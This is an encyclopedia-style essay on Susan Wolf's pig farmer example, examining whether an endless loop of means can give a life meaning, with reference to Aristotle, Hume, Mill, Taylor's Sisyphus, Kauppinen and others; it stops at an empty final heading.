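# The pig farmer example in Susan Wolf's account of meaning in life

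## The example, its source and what Wolf uses it to show

The pig farmer is an example from the philosophy of meaning in life, the part of ethics that asks what makes one person's life more meaningful than another's. A farmer buys land to grow corn to feed pigs, then uses the money from the pigs to buy more land, grow more corn and feed more pigs, and so on without end. The American philosopher Susan Wolf uses the case to illustrate a life that may lack meaning although it is busy and, by the ordinary standards of farming, successful.

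The farm runs smoothly, and the farmer has a sensible reason for each thing he does. If there is a problem, it lies in how these reasons connect. A thing has instrumental value because of what it helps to bring about, as a train ticket does. It has final value if it is worth having for its own sake, as friendship and knowledge are often thought to be. Many things have both kinds of value. The farmer uses his land to grow corn, the corn to feed pigs, and the pigs to buy more land. This is a loop of means, a series of activities in which each serves only the next and the last leads back to the first. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, whether or not it has final value. The farmer could want a bigger farm in this way, but the example leaves open whether he does.

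### Where the example comes from

Wolf presents the farmer in "The Meanings of Lives", an essay that appeared in 2007 in the anthology *Introduction to Philosophy: Classical and Contemporary Readings*. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Wolf on the Meaning of Life*, a 2019 handout that summarizes the essay for a philosophy course, describes the farmer in a single line. He buys "more land to grow more corn to feed more pigs", and the line then repeats this sequence once, ending again with the pigs.

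In a footnote, Wolf credits the example to the British philosopher David Wiggins. Her source is his *Truth, invention, and the meaning of life* (1976), a British Academy lecture that fills 48 pages of the Academy's *Proceedings*. His is the only title in the Academy's *Philosophical Lectures* series between 1960 and 1991 that mentions the meaning of life. Wolf had known the lecture for at least a decade before her own essay came out. In *Happiness and Meaning* (1997), she cites it twice and calls it "brilliant but difficult". Her thesis there was that meaning is an element of a good life, so a person with an enlightened view of her own interest would want some of it.

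The pig farmer probably does not appear in Wolf's best-known work on the subject, *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, which began as two lectures at Princeton in November 2007 and was published as a book in 2010. The examples in the lectures (Wolf, 2007) include Sisyphus, who in Greek myth must roll a stone uphill forever; a man who lives to copy out *War and Peace* by hand; and a woman whose life revolves around her pet goldfish. The book's detailed index has entries for goldfish, flagpole sitting, lawn mower racing and a ball of string, but none for pigs, farmers or Wiggins, and it lists only one page for instrumental value.

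The difference between the copyist and the farmer matters a little. Copying out Tolstoy doesn't make anyone rich, and most people would call the copyist eccentric before they asked whether his life had meaning. The farmer is a more familiar figure because he reinvests his returns in growth, as many respectable businesses do.

### Meaning, happiness, morality and purpose

Wolf's pig farmer example concerns meaning in one person's life and is not evidence about the purpose of human existence. *The Meaning of Life*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, separates meaning "in" life, which a single person can have, from meaning "of" life in a narrower sense, which only the human species as a whole could have. On whether human life has a purpose, MIT OpenCourseWare gives what it calls the standard secular response, that if no God designed people with some intention, it is implausible that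 they are here for a reason. Wolf holds that individual lives can still be meaningful. The farmer's life may have less of this meaning than his neighbor's.

Meaning is also distinct from happiness. In her Princeton lectures, Wolf lists things that give pleasure without a sense of fulfillment, such as riding a roller coaster or finding a great dress on sale. Other activities she mentions, such as training for a triathlon or caring for an ailing friend, fulfill people while exposing them to stress and disappointment. A miserable farmer's life might therefore be as meaningful as a cheerful farmer's, or more so.

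The distinction between meaning and morality is perhaps less familiar. Wolf describes visiting her brother in the hospital and staying up all night to sew her daughter a butterfly costume for Halloween. She does not think an hour in a drab room with an irritable patient is good for her. She also does not think that duty requires the costume or that it will make the world a better place. She acts out of love, and she thinks reasons of this kind, which also move people to practice the cello or weed a garden, give lives their meaning. Athletes and artists can live meaningfully without doing anything of special moral worth. Similarly, someone can judge that the farmer's life lacks meaning without accusing him of any wrongdoing. He may pay his workers well and treat his animals kindly.

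A meaningless life need not be wicked or unhappy, but Wolf argues in "The Meanings of Lives" that it is still bad because the person leading it fails to respond to certain facts. Each person is a speck in the universe, and someone who lives wholly for her own satisfaction behaves as if nothing else mattered, which is very hard to believe. Engaging with something whose value comes from outside oneself fits the facts better. Wolf thinks a life without such engagement is bad for the person who leads it, even if she never wants or misses meaning.

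MIT OpenCourseWare asks students why, if a person's own satisfaction matters at least a bit, it is a worse thing to live for than some other project that is just as small on a cosmic scale. The farmer raises a further difficulty because Wolf's argument is aimed at self-absorption, and he is not clearly self-absorbed. He may go without holidays for the sake of the farm, which is something outside himself, but the farm may not be worth serving.

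### The Blob, the Useless and the Bankrupt

Wolf develops her account of meaning by considering three kinds of lives that seem meaningless and asking what each one is missing.

The Blob spends day after day drinking beer and watching television sitcoms, in what Wolf calls "hazy passivity". The Useless are active, but to no worthwhile purpose. The Bankrupt devote themselves to something that ultimately fails. One builds up a company to hand on to his children, but new technology makes its product obsolete shortly before he retires. Another is a scientist whose rivals announce the result she was seeking a few weeks before she would have reached it. A third devotes herself to a relationship that turns out to be a fraud.

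| Kind of life | Examples | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Blob | Television and beer, day after day | Active engagement |
| The Useless | The idle rich, the overworked executive, the pig farmer | A project of positive value |
| The Bankrupt | The obsolete company, the overtaken scientist, the fraudulent relationship | Some degree of success |

Wolf combines the missing elements into a formula, on which a meaningful life is one "actively and at least somewhat successfully engaged" in one or more projects of positive value. She uses "project" broadly, to cover ongoing involvements as well as tasks with a goal. Active engagement requires more than being busy. Wolf's alienated housewife has plenty to do, but she fails the test because her heart is not in it. Wolf deliberately leaves "positive value" vague so that people with different views of what is valuable can accept the formula. She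 does rule out one reading, on which a project has positive value merely because it seems so to the person pursuing it. If that reading were right, nobody could have the experience, which Wolf takes seriously, of realizing that her life until then has not been meaningful.

Wolf classes the farmer as Useless, along with the idle rich, who hop from one amusement to another, and the corporate executive, who works all the time under great stress solely to accumulate wealth. The grouping hides some differences. The idle rich don't pursue their amusements as a means to anything else. They presumably enjoy each one for itself, and if pleasure has final value, their lives contain some, so Wolf must think that it is too slight, or too confined to themselves, to count. The executive works as a means to money, which is a final goal for him although its value is instrumental. He could in principle retire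 and spend it. The farmer never reaches a final goal, because he turns every gain back into land. He also produces something real, which the other two may not.

The pig farmer is useful to Wolf because he seems to pass her other tests. He is not passive like the Blob or unsuccessful like the Bankrupt, since each round of buying, planting and feeding succeeds and pays for the next. If his life still seems to lack meaning, the problem must be the value of what he is doing. This holds only if he cares about the farm. If he were just going through the motions, he would also fail the test of active engagement, and the example would no longer isolate the value of his project.

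Later writers have kept the three-part scheme but have not always accounted for the farmer. *Is the desire for a meaningful life a selfless desire?*, a paper that grants Wolf's account for the sake of argument, describes typical meaningless lives as having no effect on the world, whether through failure, trivial aims or lack of effort. These correspond closely to the Bankrupt, the Useless and the Blob. But the farmer has a considerable effect on the world, since he adds more land every year, so a lack of impact does not explain what is missing from his life.

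### The Fitting Fulfillment View

In the Princeton lectures Wolf recast the formula as what she calls the Fitting Fulfillment View, on which meaning comes from loving things that are worthy of love and engaging with them in a positive way. Her shorter version is that meaning arises when "subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness". She presents this as combining two pieces of popular advice: find your passion and pursue it, and get involved in something larger than yourself. Wolf takes "larger than yourself" to mean that the thing's value has its source outside you, since devotion to one frail parent can surely give a life meaning, though a parent is no larger than oneself.

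Wolf thinks neither piece of advice is enough alone. The copyist of *War and Peace* has found his passion, and so has Sisyphus Fulfilled, her name for the philosopher Richard Taylor's variant of the myth in which the gods make Sisyphus love rolling stones. Wolf thinks something desirable is still missing from such lives. Value without passion is not enough either. She considers a case in which the rolling stone, unknown to Sisyphus, scares off vultures that would otherwise spread terror and disease in a nearby community. His labor now does some good, but if he cares nothing for the people he protects, Wolf finds it hard to see why his life should count as more meaningful than before.

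The later view mainly adds a link between engagement and value. The earlier formula required both, but a reader could check for each separately. Now the person must love the thing that has the value, and in the best case she loves it partly because she sees that value. Success matters less in the later view, though one must still be able to do something about the object of one's love, or with it. Even that requirement may be demanding. In a comment printed in the 2010 book, the philosopher Robert Adams argues that a magnificent failure can make for a highly meaningful life, and he cites the leader of the failed plot to kill Hitler.

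Because of this link, the Fitting Fulfillment View implies that the farmer gains meaning from feeding people only if he cares that they eat. If he never thinks about who eats the pork, his customers are in the same position as the villagers whom Sisyphus saves from the vultures. Under the earlier formula, defending him on the ground that his pigs feed people looks strong, since feeding people is a project of positive value and he is good at it.

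All of this assumes that some things are worthy of love and others are not, which drew the sharpest criticism. Two of the book's commentators, the philosopher Nomy Arpaly and the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, would drop the assumption. Arpaly argues that no normal adult would find fulfillment in a life spent gazing at a goldfish, so we don't need a standard of objective worth to rule such a life out. Haidt adds that such a standard invites elitism and could wrongly exclude pursuits that people engage with deeply, such as breeding horses. Arpaly's argument works well for the goldfish case but less well for the farmer, because plenty of normal adults do seem to find fulfillment in making a business bigger so that it can get bigger still.

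Wolf admits that she has no theory of objective value that satisfies her, but she says that she needs only a modest kind of objectivity. In her response to the commentators, she writes that it "implies that one can be mistaken about value". A thing does not become valuable just because a person, or even a whole society, likes it. She does not mean the pure property, independent of all subjects, that Plato and G. E. Moore believed in. She also allows that value can develop around an interest that began as a brute liking. Basketball is not valuable in itself, apart from its current place in the culture, but it gives people occasions for skill and fellowship. She supposes that the sonnet has a similar history, and that even lawn mower racing can have some value.

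Pig farming would then seem to belong on the list. Farmers compare stock and teach their children the trade, and some are fond of pigs. The man in the example looks like an exception only because he is described as having no interest in his animals beyond using the money from them to buy another field.

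## Why a loop of means needs an end outside it

The farmer has a reason for each purchase, but every reason leads to another item on the same short list. Many philosophers have thought that reasons of this kind must stop somewhere, at something a person wants for itself. Applied to the farm, the thought becomes a short argument:

1. The farmer values land, corn and pigs only as means.
2. A means has value only through what it leads to.
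3. On this farm, each means leads only to more means.
4. So nothing in the loop has value.

The argument has a gap because it moves from what the farmer values to what has value. A collector may buy a painting purely as an investment, and the painting may still be worth looking at. Similarly, there could be something good on the farm that the farmer overlooks. Unless we can rule that out, the argument proves only that nothing in the loop has value by the farmer's own standards, since he can't defend the corn without mentioning the pigs, or the pigs without mentioning the land.

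### Aristotle and Hume on where reasons stop

An early form of the argument appears in Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, which opens with chains of activities in which each serves the next, as bridle-making serves riding and riding serves military strategy. In the second chapter of Book I, he adds that we cannot want everything only as a means to something else, because the series would then have no end and our desire would be "empty and vain". He makes the point in a parenthesis while introducing the chief good at which politics aims, and he doesn't defend it.

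The parenthesis supports only the claim that people want at least one thing for itself. It does not show that everyone's choices aim at a single thing, and a few chapters later Aristotle allows that there may be several final ends. He says we choose wealth and flutes for the sake of something else. We choose honor, pleasure, reason and virtue partly for themselves, since we would want them even if nothing came of them, and partly for the sake of happiness. We choose happiness only for itself. Applied to the farmer, the test is whether he would still keep pigs if they earned him no land.

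The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume came to a similar conclusion in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*. He imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man says he wants to stay healthy because sickness is painful, but he can give no reason for hating pain. He may also say that he needs his health to do his job, his job to earn money, and money to buy pleasure, but he can give no reason for wanting pleasure either. Hume thinks it impossible that "one thing can always be a reason, why another is desired".

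Hume and Aristotle disagree about what can end a chain of means. Hume's larger aim is to show that reason alone can't give us our ends, and he requires only that the last item agree with human feeling. If the farmer simply likes to watch his farm grow, he has answered Hume's question. Aristotle requires an end worth pursuing in itself, which is a higher standard and much closer to Wolf's.

### An endless line and a circle

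Aristotle and Hume both object to a series of reasons that never ends, whereas the farmer's reasons seem to go in a circle. Whether they do depends on whether we count kinds of thing or particular things. The kinds repeat, since he goes from land to corn to pigs and back to land. But he sells this year's pigs to buy a new field, and that field's corn feeds next year's pigs, so the series never returns to the same pig or field.

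The circle is a poor justification because the farmer ends up citing the very thing he set out to justify. The line avoids this defect because every field has a new justification, but each item can only pass back value that it has yet to receive. Imagine a row of people who have each promised to pay the person behind them as soon as the person in front pays up. If the person at the front is broke, nobody gets anything. If the row never ends, there is no person at the front, but nobody has any better reason to expect money.

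A real farm would be like the row with a last member. Suppose the farmer dies and his last herd dies with him, having led to nothing. By premise 2 the herd was worth nothing, so the corn that fed it was worth nothing either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier step, back to the first field he bought. But if the cycle continues "without end", there is no last herd from which to start this reasoning.

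### A herd in numbers

Some arithmetic with an imaginary herd makes the endless case easier to think about. Suppose the herd grows by a factor of 1.1 each cycle, so that 100 pigs become 110, and suppose a pig is worth only the pigs it leads to. If V is the value of one pig, and it is the same in every cycle, then

V = 1.1V

and the only finite number that satisfies this is zero. If the herd just replaces itself, the factor is exactly 1 and the equation becomes V = V. Any figure fits, from a dollar to a million, so the loop gives us no way to say what a pig is worth.

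The calculation that a pig in the growing herd is worth zero assumes that a pig's value stays the same from one cycle to the next. Without that assumption, a pig could be worth 110 now, 100 in the next cycle and about 91 in the one after that, with each figure 1.1 times the next. These values are consistent, but we have no more reason to start at 110 than at 11. Arithmetic alone therefore doesn't prove that an endless loop is worthless, but it doesn't determine the loop's value either. The farmer would need something from outside the loop to do that.

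Now let people eat a share s of each herd, and let each pig they eat be worth u, a value that doesn't depend on any further pigs. The remaining share, 1 − s, breeds and becomes 1.1(1 − s) pigs in the next cycle for every pig in this one. So

V = su + 1.1(1 − s)V

which rearranges to V = su/(1 − 1.1(1 − s)). The formula holds when s is greater than 1/11, or about 9 percent. At exactly 1/11 eating cancels growth, the herd stays the same size and the meals never stop, so the total has no limit. The same is true of any smaller share above zero.

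| Share eaten each cycle | Value of one pig now |
|---|---|
| All | u |
| Half | about 1.11u |
| 20 percent | about 1.67u |
| 10 percent | 10u |
| None | 0 |

Eating fewer pigs each cycle raises the total supply of meat because the pigs that are spared multiply. If people eat 10 percent of a herd of 100 each cycle, the herd shrinks by only 1 percent each time and eventually supplies as much meat as 1,000 pigs. But if nobody ever eats a pig, the value falls to zero.

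Something similar happens if the farmer plans one big feast. If he waits ten cycles, he gets about 2.6 times as much as he would today, and if he waits fifty, about 117 times as much. Whatever date he picks, waiting one more cycle would be better, so if he always takes the better option, he never eats. This may be the most sympathetic reading of the example, since such a farmer does want something outside the loop and has a good reason for each delay. Old age or impatience would presumably make an actual farmer stop, but only if he noticed that he would always have a reason to wait.

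### Whether the loop could supply its own end

The calculation was based on the assumption that pigs are worth nothing apart from being eaten or leading to more pigs, but the farmer might disagree. People often come to love what they first wanted only for its uses, as Mill observes of money in *Utilitarianism* (1863). He writes that money is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles, and its worth is only that of the things it buys. Yet many people want to have money more than they want to spend it, and this desire can keep growing as their desires for the things it buys fade. Mill thinks people come to desire power and fame in much the same way. He objects to such desires only when they do more harm than good to people in general, because he thinks life would offer few sources of happiness if means couldn't become pleasures in their own right.

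If this has happened to the farmer, then he no longer values land only as a means, and the loop has an end. He buys land to grow corn to feed pigs because he wants a big farm. It is harder to say whether wanting the big farm gives it value. Mill holds that the only evidence we can have that something is desirable is that people desire it, so he would count the farmer's desire in its favor. But he also says that people desire such things as part of their happiness, which fails to separate the farm from the pleasure of owning it. The pleasure may well be good for its own sake, but the land would then be a means to pleasure, and the value would still come from outside the land, the corn and the pigs.

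Mill also describes people who have no such love but carry on from habit, still doing what they first did for a reason and no longer want for itself. A farmer could have bought his first fields to support a young family and still be buying fields thirty years later, after the children have left home. Mill adds that having a habit gives us no reason to think its object good.

The value may instead lie in the work itself. The philosopher of science Moritz Schlick took this view in his 1927 essay "On the Meaning of Life", which *Moritz Schlick on the value of play* (Pollard, 2021) quotes at length. Schlick starts from a circle much like the farmer's, but one that includes nearly everyone. He argues that most of what we do keeps us alive, and that if we live mainly to do that work, we are "moving in a circle". He thinks the products of work don't help much, because most of them support more work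 and many of the rest are trash. If Schlick is right, we need to reconsider even u in the herd calculation, since people who eat only to work and work only to eat are also in a loop.

Schlick's solution is play, by which he means "activities which carry their own purpose and value within them". His main example is the artist, who enjoys making the work and, partly by accident, leaves something of lasting value. The encyclopedia entry *Schlick, Moritz* reports that, in Schlick's view, people's lives are meaningful whenever they act from joy in acting, whatever their age.

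Pollard argues that play is better understood as a state of mind than as a list of activities, and takes an example from the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi. Rico Medellin worked on an assembly line, repeating a 43-second operation almost 600 times a day. He treated it as an athlete treats a race and worked out a private routine for his tools and movements. After five years he still enjoyed the job, and had cut his best average for a day to 28 seconds. If Medellin's work can be play, the farmer's surely can too.

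This shows that the numbered argument is missing a step, because it covers land, corn and pigs but not the activity of farming. Farming might have final value even if nothing in the loop does, just as chess can be worth playing although nobody needs a checkmate. Some enjoyment, however, would still be only a means to more farming. According to Pollard, Aristotle thought of play as rest that people take in order to return to serious activity. If a farmer goes fishing on Sunday only to be fresh for work on Monday, fishing is another means in the loop.

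The contemporary philosopher Kieran Setiya would also direct the farmer's attention to the activity, for a different reason. Kauppinen, in *Against Seizing the Day*, sets out Setiya's distinction between telic activities, which aim at an endpoint, and atelic activities, which don't. Walking home is telic, while going for a walk is atelic because you can stop doing it but can't complete it. Setiya describes his own midlife crisis as the discovery that he would finish one paper, publish it and write another. He sees worth in the papers, but he objects that pursuing a goal means trying to be done with a good thing, like making friends only to part from them. He recommends finding value in the ongoing activity of philosophizing, which is complete at every moment.

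Each of the farmer's purchases is telic (it aims at an endpoint), but farming as a whole is atelic (it has no endpoint). Setiya's advice implies that the farmer should care less about buying the next field and more about plowing. But the lack of an endpoint can't be what makes an activity valuable, because expanding a farm forever has no endpoint either, so the plowing has to be worth doing while he is doing it.

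Kauppinen doubts that the farmer's work could be meaningful if the farm is pointless, because he thinks futility is "contagious". An accountant who does beautiful mathematics in order to cheat pensioners, and who begins to doubt the meaning of his life, will get little comfort from being told to concentrate on the mathematics. More generally, Kauppinen argues that a person who has no reason to pursue a goal has no reason to do the work of pursuing it. That seems too strong as a general rule. The accountant's goal is wicked, which may be why the mathematics is little comfort, and playing a game seems to be well worth doing even when its goal matters very little. The farmer's goal is at worst pointless, so his case is more like playing a game than like the accountant's fraud.

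One could also defend the loop by denying that value passes only from an end back to its means. Coherentists about knowledge hold that beliefs can justify one another without a foundation, because justification belongs to the whole web of beliefs. Land, corn and pigs might similarly have value together that none of them has alone. The closest idea in Kauppinen's paper is that projects can build on one another. A philosophy degree, for example, can show someone which questions are worth pursuing and prepare her to pursue them, so the finished project contributes to later ones. He also counts running a business among the open-ended projects that can give a life meaning, provided that running it well serves something of value.

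But Kauppinen's projects each have some value before they start helping one another, and they lead to something new, whereas a round of buying, planting and feeding equips the farmer for another round. The herd calculation suggests why mutual support isn't enough. Growth can turn a little value into a lot, but it has nothing to multiply if every pig is only a means. Coherentism about belief faces the familiar complaint that a consistent story can be entirely false. The herd that merely replaces itself has a similar problem, since every possible price is consistent. A defender could reply that some wholes are better than their parts, as a melody is better than its notes, but she would have to explain what is good about this whole without just repeating that each part is useful to the next.

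### Wanting nothing and wanting the wrong thing

The farmer could be failing in two ways. He may want nothing for its own sake, or he may want something for its own sake, such as a bigger farm, that isn't worth wanting in that way. As stated, the example describes the first failure, because every purpose it mentions is a means to something else. It doesn't rule out the second, because the description is short and could easily have left out that he loves to see the farm grow.

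A farmer who wants nothing for its own sake is hard to believe in as a real person. Hume points out that if we were indifferent to an end, we would be equally indifferent to the means, so such a farmer would have no motive to get up and feed the pigs. He might do it out of habit, but then he would fail Wolf's test of active engagement as well. The example works better if he cares about something for its own sake, most likely the growth of the farm.

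The argument from Aristotle and Hume has little force against the farmer who loves acreage for its own sake, because it shows only that he needs an end, and he already has one. To criticize that end, Wolf must rely on her condition that a project have positive value, which needs a separate defense. Almost any passion, even a fondness for pigs, would give a farmer who wants nothing for its own sake an end to pursue. But someone would have to convince the farmer who loves acreage that it doesn't deserve his passion.

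## The farmer compared with Sisyphus

The American philosopher Richard Taylor argues in *Good and Evil* (1970) that a life gets its meaning from the will of the person living it, so he would see no need to persuade the farmer to give up his love of acquiring land. His example is Sisyphus, who at first seems to accomplish even less than the farmer does.

### The stone, the temple and the glowworms

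Taylor starts with meaninglessness because he finds it easier to picture than meaning. His example is Sisyphus, whom the gods have sentenced to roll a stone to the top of a hill, from which it always rolls back down. Taylor thinks this life is meaningless because nothing comes of the work, not because the work is hard. It would have no more meaning if the stone were a pebble, or if Sisyphus had a different stone each time. Two people passing a gem back and forth forever would be just as good an example, and so would a gang of prisoners digging holes for another gang to fill in.

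Suppose the stones stay at the top and Sisyphus builds them into a beautiful, lasting temple. We might still doubt that the temple was worth the labor, but his life would no longer be wholly meaningless. In another variant, the stones keep rolling back, but the gods put a substance in his veins that makes him want to roll them, so he gets what he wants forever. Taylor at first insists that this changes only how Sisyphus sees his fate.

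Taylor then reverses the ranking, placing the Sisyphus who loves rolling stones above the one who builds a temple. Once the temple is finished, its builder has nothing to do for the rest of eternity but look at it, which Taylor calls "infinite boredom", while the Sisyphus who loves rolling stones always has another one to roll. Taylor concludes that this odd kind of meaning, which comes from wanting to do what one is doing, may be the only kind anyone could crave.

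Taylor thinks all living things are in much the same position as Sisyphus. In certain New Zealand caves, glowworms catch insects in sticky threads, and each meal keeps a worm alive until the next. The winged adults can't eat. They mate and lay eggs, and within a day or two the worms catch and eat them. A cicada larva spends seventeen years underground for a brief flight and a batch of eggs. Taylor compares life on Earth to "a vast machine, feeding on itself". He includes people, since most of their effort goes into raising children who will do the same again.

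This description would suit the pig farm well, and Taylor includes an abandoned farm, where a fence that once held a great herd lies in the weeds. The sight would sadden the people who built up the herd if they came back. But he thinks they had no need to ask what the work was for while they were absorbed in it, and have no need to ask now. If he is right, the pig farmer is a poor example of a meaningless life, because his life follows the same pattern as everyone else's.

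### Success at every round

| | Sisyphus in the myth | Sisyphus who loves rolling | The pig farmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does each round succeed? | The stone reaches the top but won't stay there | Yes, because he only wants to roll it | Yes, the pigs pay for the next field |
| Does anything accumulate? | No | No | Land, corn and pigs |
| What is each act for? | Nothing he wants | Itself | The next act |
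| Did he choose the task? | No | No, the gods chose it and gave him the desire | Presumably, and he can stop |

The Sisyphus who loves rolling his stone is almost the farmer's opposite. He does one thing purely for its own sake, whereas the farmer as described does everything for the sake of something else. The Sisyphus of the myth isn't in a loop of means, because he doesn't push the stone up in order to push it up again, and he would gladly stop.

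Failure can't explain what is wrong with the farmer's life, though it may seem to explain why the mythical Sisyphus's life is meaningless. Taylor's description covers both lives. He writes that Sisyphus's efforts would have a point if they led to something "that was not just an occasion for fresh labors of the same kind". A field that only pays for another field doesn't meet that condition. The farmer is like a Sisyphus whose stones stay on the hilltop, but who uses the growing heap only to reach more stones and never starts building a temple.

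The farmer is also a good test for any theory that ties meaning to lasting success. In *Meaningfulness and Time*, Kauppinen sums up his theory with the slogan that life is ideally meaningful "when challenging efforts lead to lasting successes". Taken alone, the slogan fits the farmer, because running a growing farm is hard work and he keeps the land he buys. Each round of expansion also builds on the last, which Kauppinen counts in a life's favor.

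Two other parts of Kauppinen's theory count against the farmer. Kauppinen thinks repetition makes a life less meaningful, even if each episode is good. Had Martin Luther King followed the Montgomery bus boycott with successful bus boycotts in Birmingham, Memphis and elsewhere, and done nothing more, his life would have been less inspiring. More fundamentally, Kauppinen requires a goal to have objective value, beyond pleasing the person who pursues it. So lasting success in enlarging the farm can add meaning only if a bigger farm has such value.

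One of Kauppinen's comparisons shows how much depends on the goal. James, a night janitor, finds $10 million after two drug dealers shoot each other, and spends the next decade in Manhattan nightclubs. Joan founds a clinic for the poor in Africa, but soldiers destroy it, and she ends up in a low-paid night job. Kauppinen stipulates that the two lives contain the same total of good and bad moments, but judges Joan's the better life to have lived. The farmer succeeds every time, unlike Joan, but his goal may lack the worth that hers had.

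### Whether loving the loop would be enough

Most later writers reject Taylor's conclusion. Wiggins, whose lecture was Wolf's source for the farmer example, seems to have rejected it too. Kauppinen, following the philosopher Neil Levy, finds in Wiggins's work elements of the view that a meaningful life needs both the person's own endorsement and a purpose with objective value. On that view, a farmer who loves the repeating cycle of his work meets only the first condition.

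Wolf can think of only two explanations for how Sisyphus Fulfilled, the one who loves stone rolling, could find it fulfilling. Either the substance in his veins deludes him into seeing something in stone rolling that isn't there, or it dulls his mind so that he no longer notices how futile the task is or imagines anything better. Either way, he is worse off in at least one respect than before the gods took pity on him. Wolf thinks delusion is more likely because, in her view, finding something fulfilling partly involves seeing it as good independently of oneself.

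Neither explanation fits the farmer easily. Nobody has drugged him, and he can judge soil, weather and pork prices, so his intelligence is intact. If he is deluded, he is making the common mistake of thinking that size is good in itself, when it is good only for what it makes possible. The idea of a dulled mind may still partly apply, because a farmer who works through every hour of daylight may never compare his life with others he could lead, even though nothing is wrong with his imagination.

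Wolf's two explanations also do not cover a farmer who admits that a thousand acres are no better than a hundred but still enjoys buying the next field. By her definition, he is enjoying himself without being fulfilled. Taylor could accept that and ask why it matters, since his Sisyphus needs only the desire to roll stones and does not need an opinion about their worth.

The farmer's love of his work is in one way harder to defend than Sisyphus's. Wolf allows that some people will think Sisyphus may as well love rolling stones, since he has to do it. The farmer could sell his farm, and his love of the loop may keep him from doing so. In the 2010 book Wolf adds that an activity can have a little independent value and still not deserve the time someone gives it, given what else that person could do. This point applies to the farmer, who presumably has plenty of alternatives, but hardly to Sisyphus,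 who has none.

### The people who eat the pork

Probably the most natural objection to using the farmer as an example of a meaningless life is that his pigs feed people, whereas Sisyphus helps nobody. One answer, from Wolf's case of the vultures, is that the good a person does adds meaning to his life only if he cares about it. She says the same about a man who smokes marijuana all day and whose smoke drifts next door, easing the pain of a neighbor with AIDS.

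The farmer differs from Sisyphus and the smoker because he knows that his pork feeds people, and this is not an accidental side effect of his business, since he buys his next field with what customers pay for the pork. But Wolf doesn't think a less accidental connection to value is enough for meaning. A conscripted soldier or an assembly-line worker may know that his work is valuable and still reasonably feel that something is missing if he can't identify with it or take pride in it.

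Unlike those workers, the farmer need not be alienated from what he does. A farmer might love expanding his farm while his pigs feed a whole town. His work fulfills him and contributes to something whose value lies outside him, so he meets both conditions of what Wolf calls the Bipartite View, which doesn't require the two to be connected. She rejects that view, partly because she would find it puzzling if one kind of value depended on two unrelated conditions. He falls short on her own Fitting Fulfillment View, because he loves the farm's growth but the value lies in the food it provides. Anyone who thinks that feeding a town makes his life more meaningful, whatever he loves about the work, has a reason to prefer the Bipartite View.

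It is also unclear how much he would have to care. In her response to the book's commentators, Wolf discusses a scientist whose research comes to nothing but who has helped her students and colleagues along the way. The scientist presumably helped them intentionally, "even if not very self-consciously", and Wolf finds value and meaning in that. By that standard, the farmer doesn't have to think constantly about the people who eat his meat. It might be enough that he takes trouble over its quality.

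Wolf herself asks why being useful to someone else should count for so much. Suppose a spectator enjoyed watching Sisyphus roll his stone. If that would give Sisyphus's life meaning, it is puzzling why such a small thing should matter. If it wouldn't, Wolf needs to say more about what kind of outside value counts. Haidt compares two people who find meaning in being of value to each other to two people who earn a living by taking in each other's laundry. Feeding people is more important than entertaining a spectator, but Haidt's comparison suggests that having more people be useful to one another may not solve the farmer's problem.

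*Meaning in life and the metaphysics of value* (Evers, 2017) quotes a passage in which the philosopher Thomas Nagel imagines us learning that other creatures are raising us for meat. Nagel writes that our lives might then mean something to those creatures, but it isn't clear how that would make our lives meaningful to us. Similarly, the townspeople may have good reason to be glad of the farmer, but that doesn't settle what his work means for him.

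### What subjectivists can say

The farmer and Sisyphus often appear together in arguments against subjectivism about meaning, the view that the right attitudes are enough to make a life meaningful. Evers quotes a list by the philosopher Thaddeus Metz of lives that subjectivism would wrongly count as meaningful. It includes a Sisyphus who wants to roll his stone, a person who devotes herself to keeping exactly 3,732 hairs on her head, and someone who, like the farmer, grows more corn to feed more hogs to buy more land to grow more corn.

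The philosopher Harry Frankfurt accepts subjectivism. Wolf notes that he agrees with her that love is important to a meaningful life but rejects her requirement that its object be worthy. He would presumably have no objection to a farmer who loves acreage, only to one who loves nothing. According to Evers, Frankfurt supports his position partly by observing that attempts to make sense of objective value "tend to turn out badly".

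Evers shares the doubts about objective value but denies that they support subjectivism about meaning. The question of what makes a life meaningful is separate from the question of what kind of fact a value is, if it is a fact at all. J. J. C. Smart, for example, was a utilitarian who held that moral statements express attitudes. Similarly, someone can believe that the farmer's life lacks meaning, by a standard that requires more than satisfied desires, and that this standard depends on human responses. Metz's list may show that some activities are better sources of meaning than others, but it doesn't show that their value is independent of what anyone cares about.

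Wolf would point again to people who come to see their lives as empty, and she thinks they are discovering a mistake. Evers replies that they may be judging their old standards by their new ones. A farmer who decides at sixty that he has wasted his life could be doing this, which would explain why he condemns his earlier self. But he probably also believes that his new standards are better, and that belief is harder to explain without saying that he was wrong before.

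Parmer (2021), in *Meaning in Life and Becoming More Fulfilled*, defends subjectivism more directly by denying that Sisyphus Fulfilled's work is futile, unproductive or pointless. Sisyphus wants to roll the stone up the hill repeatedly, and he succeeds. His success brings him pleasure, and the work has its point in itself, as a walk or a game of tag can. This defense suits the farmer less well, because he farms to pay for a bigger farm. It applies to him only if he also enjoys farming, or expanding, for its own sake.

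On Parmer's own view, a person's life becomes meaningful for her through a process of becoming more fulfilled. She must aim to do something well, and doing it well must be part of what benefits a person, a thing or a practice. It must also require her to care more deeply or richly, or to do more, than she has so far. The process counts even if she never completes it. Playing the piano offers more meaning than flip cup, a simple drinking game, because a pianist can keep finding new ways to play well. Sisyphus, who might at least discover a quicker path up the hill, has a somewhat meaningful life but misses out on a better one.

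Parmer describes a master pianist who will never again change in how she plays or how she cares about playing. Playing more adds no further meaning to her life, and she could reasonably have a midlife crisis. A subjectivist can raise the same objection to a farmer who repeats a perfected routine, but not to one who is still learning to breed healthier pigs.

However, the condition about doing more could undermine this result. If farming ten fields counts as doing more than farming nine, a farmer who cares about the size of his farm could keep becoming more fulfilled forever. Since Parmer suggests measuring meaning by how long this process can last, endless expansion would rank among the most meaningful activities. Parmer could avoid this by requiring new kinds of activity rather than more of the same, which fits the piano example better.

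### Who is to judge a farmer

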